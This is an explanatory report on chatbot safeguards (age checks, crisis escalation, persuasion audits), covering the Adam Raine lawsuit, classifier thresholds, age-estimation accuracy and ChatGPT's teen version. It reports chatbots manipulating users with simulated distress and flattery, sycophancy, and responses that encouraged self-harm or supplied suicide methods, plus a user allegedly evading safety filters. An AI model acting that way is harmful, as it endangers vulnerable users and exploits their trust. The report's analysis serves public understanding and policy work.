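# Age Checks, Crisis Escalation and Persuasion Audits for AI Chatbots

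## What are the three safeguards, and what is each meant to prevent?

Age gates, crisis escalation and persuasion audits are three safeguards for chatbots, which are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that converse in ordinary language. An age gate blocks children from using a chatbot or changes what it does for them. Crisis escalation passes the case of a user in danger, usually of suicide, to a person who can help. A persuasion audit is a structured test of whether a chatbot tries to change people's beliefs or behaviour, how it does so, and how far it succeeds.

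About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, and 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for the state legislature. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot sold as a companion, and JCOTS concluded that policy should not treat "AI companions" as a separate category. Many laws still single out companion chatbots, meaning chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some define the term so broadly that ChatGPT may count. The operator is the company that makes a chatbot available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model.

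### What each safeguard does

An age gate is meant to prevent harms that depend on the user being a child, such as exposure to sexual content and attachment to the chatbot. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that long exposure to artificial intimacy may impair a young person's capacity for relationships with people. The operator runs the gate and needs a method of age assurance, which can be as weak as asking for a birth date or as strong as requiring a driving licence. These checks usually happen at sign-up. An operator can also estimate age later from how someone uses the account, which OpenAI calls "age prediction" in ChatGPT, and the gate may then block someone who has used the product for months. Age gates don't protect adults, and JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors.

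Crisis escalation takes place during a conversation and depends on the operator's software detecting from the user's messages that something is wrong. The mildest response is a crisis referral, in which the chatbot names or links to a hotline, an emergency service or a professional, and the user decides whether to get in touch. Escalation goes further by alerting someone else, such as a reviewer at the company, a counsellor, a relative or the police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that go to the parents of teenage users, and announces a "trusted contact" whom adults could name in advance. The operator can't complete this process alone, because someone else has to respond, and the user may not want that person involved. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop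 with AI companies and clinicians, lists as one unsolved problem that some people in crisis would rather keep talking to the AI.

Persuasion audits deal with manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. JCOTS describes chatbots that respond to a goodbye with simulated distress, and users who come under pressure to buy things or disclose private information against their own interest. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, citing the flattery and imitated emotion of some of its models as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Testing a model can't settle what the company intended, but an audit can measure the model's propensity, which is how often it attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques, and its efficacy,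 which is how far those attempts change what people believe or do. A developer can audit its own model before release, but academic researchers and other outsiders usually have to wait until the model is public.

Age gates and crisis escalation act on individual users, for example by restricting a fifteen-year-old's use or connecting a man in distress with a counsellor. An audit produces knowledge about a model, which makes users safer only if someone acts on it, for instance by retraining the model or withholding it. At present, it is mostly the developer who can act. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots, so outsiders often have little to act on.

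### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when a trusted person might have sent him to professional help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). By their count, he mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Its court filing says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he broke the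 terms of use and disguised his intentions to get round the safety filters. The family's lawyer disputes this account and blames the company for releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns that it flattered users (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). OpenAI objected that the complaint quotes the chats selectively (*Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court joined the case to eleven others (*Order Re*, 2026). By December there were 33, and the families were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI was legally responsible (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). California's legislature has passed a child-safety bill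 named after him, Adam's Law (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

If both sides' counts are right, software detected signs of danger hundreds of times and pointed to help more than a hundred times. All of that can happen without any person learning of the case. Escalation is meant to ensure that someone does.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

A court ruling on who was responsible for one death would not show how often chatbots make people worse, and the evidence on that is limited. JCOTS found little scientific support for a population-wide causal link, but growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional harms, including dependence, delusional thinking and self-harm. People who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more, which would produce a correlation even if the chatbots had no effect on them. OpenAI makes roughly this argument about one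 person when it points to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Most of the studies are also small or short, and chatbots change so fast that a result from 2022 may not hold for the same product in 2024.

A 2026 study cited in the review examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. This is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously, but it gives very little indication of how often they do so with other users, because all 19 already believed that a chatbot had harmed them.

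Another study that JCOTS cites provides stronger evidence of causation. Researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to groups that talked to chatbots under different conditions. Participants whose chatbot agreed with them uncritically, a behavior known as sycophancy, afterwards felt that dealing with other people took more effort and were less satisfied with their social lives. Because the researchers chose who got which treatment, prior illness is a much less likely explanation. But these findings don't show that sycophancy leads to suicide.

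In several small studies, however, loneliness, depression or anxiety fell over days or weeks of chatbot use. In one study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

Fraser and colleagues treat the known deaths as "sentinel events", rare cases that don't establish a general causal link but do expose a plausible mechanism. The cases share emotionally intense exchanges, reinforcement of harmful beliefs, and the absence of anything that interrupted the conversation or brought in a human. Fraser and colleagues also suspect that official records miss many such deaths, because coroners and clinicians rarely ask about AI use. Their reading of the cases seems right, since the deaths justify looking for a remedy but don't show how large the problem is or whether a given remedy works. JCOTS accepted that the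 remedies are untested but still recommended legislation, because it believed that the worst harms need mitigation now and that voluntary commitments by social media companies had mostly failed. Partnership on AI worries instead that companies will have to follow mandates that contradict one another or lack evidence.

### Classifiers, thresholds and two kinds of error

Age gates and crisis escalation both depend on sorting people correctly. This is usually done with a classifier, a program that uses information about a case to assign it to a category. An email spam filter, for example, gives each message a score, say from 0 to 1, for how much it resembles spam. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a message goes to the junk folder. A false positive is a case the filter wrongly flags, such as a genuine message that ends up in junk, and a false negative is a case it should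 have flagged but didn't, such as spam that reaches the inbox.

Imagine that 10,000 messages arrive and 2,000 of them are spam. With invented figures, one and the same filter might perform like this:

| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed (false negatives) | Genuine messages in junk (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,960 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 800 | 40 |

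Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lets through 360 more genuine messages and 600 more pieces of spam. Lowering it to 0.2 does the reverse. Moving the threshold always trades one error for the other because the messages' scores stay the same. Reducing both errors at once requires a better filter. An age gate works the same way. A false negative is a child whom the operator treats as an adult, and a false positive is an adult whom it treats as a child.

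How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the whole group. In the mailbox above, it is 20%. At the middle threshold, the filter catches 90% of the spam and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine mail, so 1,800 of its 2,200 flags are right, or 82%. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were spam, the same filter at the same threshold would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 495 genuine messages, so only 15% of its flags would be right. The share falls only because there is less spam to find. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of true cases that the classifier catches and *f* the share of all other cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

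Crises are far rarer than spam. Fraser and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 0.15% for suicidal ideation or intent on its platform, which has around 800 million users. They describe this as a share of interactions, but their total of more than a million a week fits a share of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million incorrectly every week. Roughly one flag in eight would be right, and the detector would miss 120,000 people.

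Whether eight million false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm sets off. An unnecessary visit from the police can do much more harm than an unnecessary hotline number, which only irritates the user for a moment. So an operator might reasonably set a low threshold for referral and a much higher one for escalation, knowing that the higher one will miss people. Even with a perfect detector of suicidal conversations, the operator would have to guess which users will act on those thoughts, and Partnership on AI rates the predictive power of any such assessment as low.

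## How can an operator tell that a user is a child?

Most age gates for chatbots depend on whether the user is under 18. An operator can ask the user's age, guess it from behaviour, account data or writing (age inference), guess it from a physical trait such as a face or voice (age estimation), or rely on an official record such as a passport (age verification). The last two methods in the table reuse a check that someone has already made. The others are listed roughly from least to most demanding for the user.

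| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the data | What goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | A date the user types | An age | The operator | A false date |
| Inference from behaviour | Account history, hours of use, topics | A guess, such as "probably under 18" | The operator | A child with little history or on an adult's account |
| Inference from conversation | The text of the chat | A guess with a confidence score | The operator | A child who gives no clues |
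| Voice estimation | A recording | An estimated age | The operator or an outside firm | A child who sounds older |
| Facial estimation | A selfie or short video | An estimated age | An outside firm, or only the user's device | A child who looks older |
| Identity document | A photo or chip data, often with a selfie | A birth date, or "over 18" | Usually an outside firm | A child who uses the account afterwards |
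| Signal from an operating system or app store | A single age check or a parent's setting | An age or age range | The device or its maker | A wrong setting or a borrowed device |
| Cryptographic proof | A credential from a bank, government or age-checking firm | "Over 18" and nothing else | The issuer and the user's device | A borrowed device |

### Stated age and behaviour

The cheapest method is to ask for a birth date at sign-up, but a child can defeat it by typing a different year. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment carried out in summer and autumn 2026, testers for the American non-profit Common Sense Media opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) leaves self-declaration out of its comparison of methods because nothing enforces it. Asking is still worthwhile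 because teenagers who answer honestly get the right treatment from their first message.

Behavioural inference uses software to estimate a user's age from records that the operator mostly holds already, such as when someone logs in and how they use the product. The user doesn't have to do anything. The operator can repeat the estimate for as long as the account exists, so it might notice that a child has taken over an adult's account. Lueks and colleagues think no other method can do that. But inference doesn't work on a new account, which has no history to analyse. Lueks and colleagues also doubt that behaviour can easily separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and an age limit of 18 requires separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

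Shared family computers can also cause mistakes. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* says that a child can inherit an "adult" profile from whoever used the device before, and the software may then misjudge the child's age with high confidence.

More data probably improves guesses about a user's age, which gives operators a reason to collect it. Australia's trial of age-assurance technology considered adding electoral enrolment, school year and email history to a platform's own records. Guessing age from users' activity takes the least effort, but it is also among the least popular methods. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks their activity for this purpose, while two-thirds were comfortable showing an identity card.

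### Inferring age from a conversation

Some chatbots run inside another company's app and receive only the conversation. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues described a detector for this situation in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*.

An operator's main difficulty is working out whom a clue is about. A user who writes, "My son has mock exams next week and he won't talk to me," is a parent, even though school exams and family quarrels are typical teenage subjects. Someone of 16 or 40 could write, "I hated mock exams, and Mum made them worse."

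The detector consists of a general language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a surrounding set of instructions, checks and stored examples that Zhang and colleagues call a harness. It works in this order:

1. The software decides whether to look for a user's age at all. It does so only if the task concerns someone's age, stage of education or risk as a minor. One mention of school or an upset tone isn't enough, because a trigger that broad would profile people needlessly.
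2. The model assigns each clue to a person. It discards clues about anyone other than the speaker, along with memories of school, quoted text and the chatbot's own earlier speculation.
3. It weighs the remaining clues. Secondary-school homework or a settled adult responsibility counts heavily. Emotion, family conflict and style of writing count only if several of them fit together and nothing stronger contradicts them.
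4. It sorts the evidence under four headings: what the speaker is trying to do, how they describe themselves, how they behave, and what their timetable looks like. School hours and night shifts, for instance, point to different ages.
5. It returns a verdict of minor or adult, a confidence score and the evidence. Each piece of direct evidence must be a short quotation, or very nearly one, from the current conversation, which makes it harder for the model to invent support for its verdict.

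The software also retrieves up to three similar conversations for comparison, but the model isn't allowed to use them as evidence about the current speaker. Some of the rules came from a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which analysed the detector's mistakes and proposed changes to the harness. The researchers' software adopted a change only if it improved at least one measure and didn't make the detector worse at recognising minors. It accepted 11 of 25 proposals.

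If a conversation contains too little evidence, the detector labels the user "not a minor", so a twelve-year-old who only asks for a pancake recipe will pass as an adult. Zhang and colleagues stress that this label doesn't verify adulthood, and suggest that a real service could ask the user a question or apply cautious settings instead.

The detector was trained and tested on 8,328 artificial conversations in Chinese. Some were based on anonymised requests for psychological help, others on school textbooks and adult courses. To make the task harder, many of the adult speakers were university students or people preparing for professional exams. Speakers stated their stage of life in the training conversations but only implied it in the test conversations. The harness made the model more accurate. However, fifty human readers judged only about 73% of a deliberately difficult selection correctly,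 so some conversations may not contain enough information to tell whether the user is a child.

The design is careful, but Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that it works on a real platform, where people change the subject, joke and lie. They warn operators not to let its output alone trigger any high-stakes automatic action, and they want human review and an appeal for doubtful cases.

### Voices, faces and documents

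Age estimation usually requires the user to supply new data. In a voice check, the user speaks into a microphone and software estimates their age from speech patterns. Face checks are more common. Persona, an identity-checking firm whose clients include OpenAI, asks for a selfie and measures its lighting, blur and face size. If the picture is poor, the app tells the user how to improve it. The image then goes to Persona's servers, where a neural network trained on more than a million faces estimates the user's age.

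The client decides how to use the estimated age. Estimates for teenagers are typically off by a year or two, so Persona recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years. For a limit of 18, an operator following this advice would accept only people with an estimated age of about 21 or more. It would have to offer a different check to adults whose estimates fall below that, including most 19-year-olds.

Software that estimates age from a selfie can run on the user's own device. Discord, a messaging platform, does it this way and receives only an age signal, so neither Discord nor its vendors get the image. This removes a privacy risk but doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and EFF, an American digital-rights group, considers inaccuracy the main problem with face scans.

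An identity document is far more reliable evidence of age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, or uses a phone to read the document's chip, which is harder to forge. The firm that checks the document often asks for a selfie too, to confirm that it belongs to the user. The firm needs only the birth date but usually sees everything else on the document. Alternatively, the user can log in to a bank, mobile operator or government service that already has their age on record and let it inform the chatbot's operator. The bank may then learn which chatbot its customer uses. Both methods exclude people without the right documents or accounts, many of whom are young. Lueks and colleagues note that German law requires an identity document only from the age of 16.

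### Reusing a check

An operating system or app store can signal a user's age. The device establishes the age once, or a parent enters it, and the device passes the result to any service that requests it. A chatbot's operator could act on the signal with very little work and would never handle an image of the user's face or an identity document. However, the operator has to trust whatever the device sends and can't tell whether the setting is correct or whether a child has picked up a parent's tablet.

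A cryptographic proof solves part of this problem, because the operator can check that a trusted organisation established the age. Suppose a bank issues a digital credential with a customer's birth date *d* and the bank's signature *s*, and the customer stores it in a wallet app. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the app sends a mathematical proof that it holds a birth date *d* at least 18 years ago and the bank's valid signature *s* on *d*. The operator can verify this proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, without learning *d* or *s*.

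Hiding the signature matters as much as hiding the date. If the operator saw *s*, the bank could later recognise it and find out where its customer had been, and the operator could link the customer's visits. A simpler scheme gives each user a batch of single-use vouchers with serial numbers. The operator can't link visits if the user uses a new voucher each time, but the bank could still trace a voucher by its number. Lueks and colleagues recommend untraceable credentials, although these take more work to build. They also point out that better cryptography can't stop an adult from doing the check for a child. Once the credential is on the child's phone, every later proof will be valid.

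### How ChatGPT decides

ChatGPT combines several of these methods. OpenAI announced its plan in September 2025, began introducing age prediction in January 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users under 18, in August 2026.

OpenAI first uses the age a user gives at sign-up. Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT's teen version. For other accounts, a model predicts whether the user is likely to be under 18. This prediction can override the stated birth date and can change over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) names four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Voice isn't on either list, although ChatGPT has a voice mode. Neither document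 gives the weight of each signal or the score at which an account changes category.

Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) reported OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version if the company's tools couldn't confidently predict a user's age. OpenAI repeated in January that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure or has incomplete information. Zhang and colleagues' detector does the opposite when it has little evidence.

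Common Sense Media's test results are hard to reconcile with that default. Its testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, spent seven days writing about middle school, locker combinations and puberty, and said outright that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged their age in its replies, but the operator's age gate still treated the accounts as adults' and never switched them to the teen version. Either the default is narrower than it sounds, or the operator relies heavily on a stated adult age.

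Logged-out users are a further problem because they have no account history. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked at the launch how well OpenAI detects teenagers among them.

Once an account is in the teen category, OpenAI changes how ChatGPT behaves without moving the user to a different model. Common Sense Media describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. A content filter, which the teenager can't switch off, reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers see no advertisements, and they get reminders to take breaks and warnings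 before they upload sensitive images. A study mode guides them through homework with questions. Parents who link their own account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

Common Sense Media found no difference in how these settings applied to teen-version accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13, but its help page describes no separate outcome for children under 13 whom the prediction model flags.

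An adult whom the model has wrongly moved to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using that version in the meantime. The appeal goes through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona checks the birth date on any document and compares its photograph with the selfie. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age prediction but not the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI removes the teen settings if the check confirms that the person is an adult, but may keep them if the check fails.

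After a successful appeal, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This keeps the adult from being misclassified as a minor again, and some users may prefer showing a document once to having their habits analysed indefinitely. But OpenAI also loses the one method by which it might notice if the adult later hands the account to a child.

### Layering cheap and strict checks

ChatGPT follows a common pattern, with a simple check for everyone and a stricter one for doubtful cases. Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, adopted a process with more steps in late 2025. Its own software and outside tools first look for signs that a user is under 18. Anyone they flag immediately loses access to the adult version and can appeal with a selfie. If the selfie is inconclusive, the last resort is a government document, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site that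 relied on an employee's Reddit posts. Discord asks for extra steps only if it can't confirm that someone is an adult and that person wants to use age-restricted areas or settings. People who decline keep their accounts, friends and messages.

Layering age checks can reduce the number of adults who have to show documents. Take an invented service with a million users, 100,000 of them under 18. If it demanded documents from everyone, 900,000 adults would have to show theirs. Suppose instead that a behavioural check flags 85% of the children and 5% of the adults, and the operator moves those 85,000 children and 45,000 adults to the teen version. If all 45,000 adults appeal and a selfie check confirms that four in five are adults, only 9,000 need to show a document.

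The behavioural check passes the other 15,000 children as adults, so they never face the selfie or document check. An appeal can clear adults who were wrongly flagged, but it can't catch these children. Some flagged children may also be cleared on appeal, such as a 17-year-old who looks 22. To catch more children, the operator has to lower the threshold on the first check. This flags more adults by mistake, but an easy appeal makes those mistakes easier to tolerate.

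### Shutting children out or giving them a different version

As with crisis alarms, the right threshold depends partly on what happens to the users an operator flags. ChatGPT switches them to a different version. Character.AI took away its main feature, open-ended chat with its characters. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose this feature by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit in stages. They could still make videos, stories and streams.

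A third arrangement withholds access until the user completes a check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that in Italy, where the law requires age verification, the company can deactivate the account of someone who misses the deadline. The user can recover the account by completing a check with another company, Stripe, but this doesn't remove the teen settings. To remove them, an adult must still complete a check with Persona.

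Mistaking an adult for a child does less harm when the operator only moves that person to a teen version. An adult whom OpenAI takes for a teenager can still use ChatGPT to write code or plan a holiday, whereas the same mistake on Character.AI removes the main reason for using the product. An operator with a usable teen version can therefore treat users as minors on weaker evidence.

Excluding children protects them more dependably than a teen version does if the age check identifies them, because a feature they can't use can't harm them. A teen version is only as safe as its filters and instructions, and Common Sense Media still rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after the teen version launched. But exclusion also denies children the product's benefits. Lueks and colleagues object that social media bans may infringe children's rights to information, education and free expression,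 and this objection applies at least as strongly to a general chatbot that teenagers use for homework. Exclusion probably also gives children a stronger reason to lie about their age, and those who succeed get the adult version without the teen protections.

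## How often do age checks get it wrong?

A teen version protects only the children whom the operator's age check identifies as minors. The most thorough public tests of how many children age checks miss are of software that estimates age from faces.

### How to test an age check

To measure how accurately software estimates age, a tester needs a large group of people whose true ages are on record. The tester gives the software each person's photograph, voice or messages, but not their age, and compares its estimates with the records. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old is 19 and a 30-year-old is 29, its mean absolute error is two years.

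That average is a poor guide to how well an age gate works. With a limit of 18, software that estimates a 60-year-old's age as 50 still correctly lets an adult in despite a ten-year error, but estimating a 17-year-old's age as 19 lets a child in with an error of only two years. A useful test therefore also counts how many people the software wrongly admits or blocks at each age near the limit.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the main public test of age-estimation software. Companies submit their software, and NIST tries it on about eleven million photographs from government files: visa pictures from Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices and webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which NIST updates as new software comes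 in. They warn that the mix of ages in a sample can distort a test. Too many 14-year-olds, for example, will make the software look better than it is, because few 14-year-olds look like adults. They also split the results by sex, region of birth and type of picture, since software that does well on average can still pass most children in one group as adults.

When a child passes an age check, NIST calls the result a "false positive", but an operator looking for children would call it a false negative. The same term can therefore refer to opposite errors in different reports.

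The test has no pass mark. It also leaves out make-up, disguises and people who try again after failing, all of which an operator needs to know about. European Commission guidelines, as Lueks and colleagues summarise them, also cover whether a check works reliably outside the laboratory and how well it resists circumvention. McConvey (2026) reports in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public draft* that a draft international standard with guidance on comparing verification, estimation and inference became public in September 2026.

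### What NIST found

For a legal limit of 18, many operators set the software's limit at 25 and ask anyone who appears younger for stronger proof. The August 2025 edition of NIST's report covers 33 algorithms. On the immigration-office portraits, they put these shares of people at 25 or over:

| True age | Lowest of the 33 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
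| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

Error rates depend heavily on which software an operator buys. The strictest algorithm, from the French firm Idemia, passed about one 17-year-old in fifty, and the most lenient passed more than half. In the last two rows, a pass is the right result, but Idemia's algorithm is so strict that it would ask 90% of 20-year-olds for further proof.

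Newer results are hard to compare with these. In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the German firm Dermalog had the lowest error rate for under-18s at a limit of 25, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The lowest overall rate in the August 2025 edition was 0.3%. The older software didn't get worse, so NIST has probably changed the mix of ages or photographs behind the figure. NIST refreshed the results again on 29 July (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). The ranking of the algorithms also changes with the weight given to each age, the group of people, the image resolution and the limit, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*. The top-ranked product may therefore not be the best one for a particular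 operator's users.

Age estimation from photographs has improved slowly. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

### What a buffer buys

To see what a buffer above the legal limit does, suppose that a program's estimates scatter around a person's true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, so that about two-thirds of them fall within three years of the truth. A 16-year-old passes a limit of 18 if the estimate is at least two years too high. Two years is 0.67 standard deviations, and 25% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives the other figures:

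| Software's limit | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 25% |
| 21 | 5% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 95% |

With no buffer, the check misclassifies a quarter of each group. A limit of 25 stops almost all 16-year-olds, but also almost all 20-year-olds. Persona's advice implies a limit of about 21, a compromise that would still pass 9% of 17-year-olds in this example.

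Real software makes more errors at the high limit than the bell curve predicts. For people aged 18 to 24, the algorithm from Regula, another firm in NIST's test, has a mean absolute error of 2.2 years on the office portraits, slightly below the 2.4 years of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. Yet it passed 1.2% of 16-year-olds at a limit of 25, about nine times the curve's prediction. Very large overestimates are evidently more common than a bell curve would produce.

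Hanaoka and colleagues advise against choosing age-gate software by its average error. Algorithms from Cognitec and Innovatrics both missed by 2.5 years on average for people aged 18 to 24, but with the age limit set at 25, Cognitec's passed 2.7% of 17-year-olds and Innovatrics' passed 5.5%.

The software also tends to overestimate some people's ages. NIST tested the algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Every algorithm's estimates were off by at least three years on average and tended to be too high, for unknown reasons. A teenager whose age is overestimated in this way could repeatedly pass a check with a three-year buffer.

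The estimates of Kalina's age also changed by one to three years, on average, from one day's photograph to the next. Talking, smiling and frowning changed the estimates for another man in a one-minute video. A child who narrowly fails an age check may therefore pass on a second attempt with a different expression.

An operator can raise the limit further. When NIST raised it from 25 to 28 for Idemia's algorithm, the share of 17-year-olds who passed fell from 1.9% to 0.7%, but the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who fell below the limit rose from 14% to 19%. Whether that's a good trade depends on what those adults have to do next, which may be impossible for someone without a passport or driving licence.

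### Sex, birthplace and picture quality

Most of the algorithms wrongly pass girls more often than boys. With the age limit set at 25, the newest algorithm from the British firm Yoti in the August 2025 edition passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys the same age.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues consider skin tone technically difficult to recover from a photograph, and they expect software to respond to many other features too, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. Their results can't show how an algorithm treats people with darker and lighter skin from the same region, so they can't establish that a product works equally well on all skin tones.

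Error rates can vary widely by region of birth. One algorithm from the firm Neurotechnology classed 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe as 25 or older, and 84% of those born in West Africa. The company's next version reduced the West African figure to 10% but still misclassified 37% of boys born in East Asia, about as many as before. Idemia's newer algorithm misclassified no more than 3% of boys from any of the six regions, so gaps as wide as Neurotechnology's are avoidable.

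Here the software lets in too many children from certain groups, whereas complaints about bias in age checks often concern adults who can't get in. Those children lose the protection without anyone noticing, because a family whose 17-year-old son gets the adult version has no reason to suspect that the software overestimated his age from his face.

The gaps between groups seem to be narrowing. Biometric Update reported smaller differences in the software that companies submitted by May 2026. It also reported that in February 2026, an algorithm from the firm ROC had the lowest mean absolute error of any entry for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. Those are average errors, so the share of children who pass could still differ between groups.

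Poor pictures make age estimates less accurate. The border photographs come from webcams and have lower contrast and more heads at an angle. For people aged 18 to 24, the error of Jumio's algorithm rose from 3.4 years on the office portraits to 5.6 years on the border photographs, while the error of Idemia's newer algorithm barely changed. Glasses also raised the estimates of some algorithms and lowered those of others. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably more like the webcam pictures than the portraits, so an operator should expect more mistakes than in the best test results.

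### ChatGPT's 12%

OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT uses account data and behaviour, so NIST's results don't apply to it. An error rate became public in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper also put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

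The figure came out because of "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it in October 2025. With this feature, a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult would not only miss some protections but also have access to erotica. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, arguing that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to use it. Keegan recounts in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* that people inside the company gave similar warnings and pointed to the errors in age estimation.

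In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and also cited internal concerns and technical challenges, so the age errors were probably one reason among several. The company said the feature was still coming but set no new date. The age-prediction system stayed in use and now helps decide who gets the teen version.

To see what a 12% miss rate could mean, imagine a service with 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adults. The total is close to the billion weekly users that OpenAI claims. The press accounts give no error rate for adults, so assume that the system wrongly flags 5% of them:

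| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million minors | 88 million | 12 million |
| 900 million adults | 45 million | 855 million |

The system flags 133 million accounts, and 45 million of them, about a third, belong to adults. If the error rate for adults were 10%, adults would make up slightly more than half of all flags. If it were 1%, they would make up about one in eleven.

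Twelve million is probably too high for ChatGPT. If the 12% describes the prediction model alone, it applies only to minors who claimed to be adults at sign-up, and nobody outside the company knows how many did. The 12% also isn't broken down by age, and missing mostly 17-year-olds would be much less worrying than missing 13-year-olds at the same rate.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tested ChatGPT for Teens, got a far worse result. Its testers spent a week posing as teenagers on adult accounts and sent about 1,000 prompts without ever triggering the teen version, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026). The Institute takes money from philanthropists and industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it keeps full editorial control.

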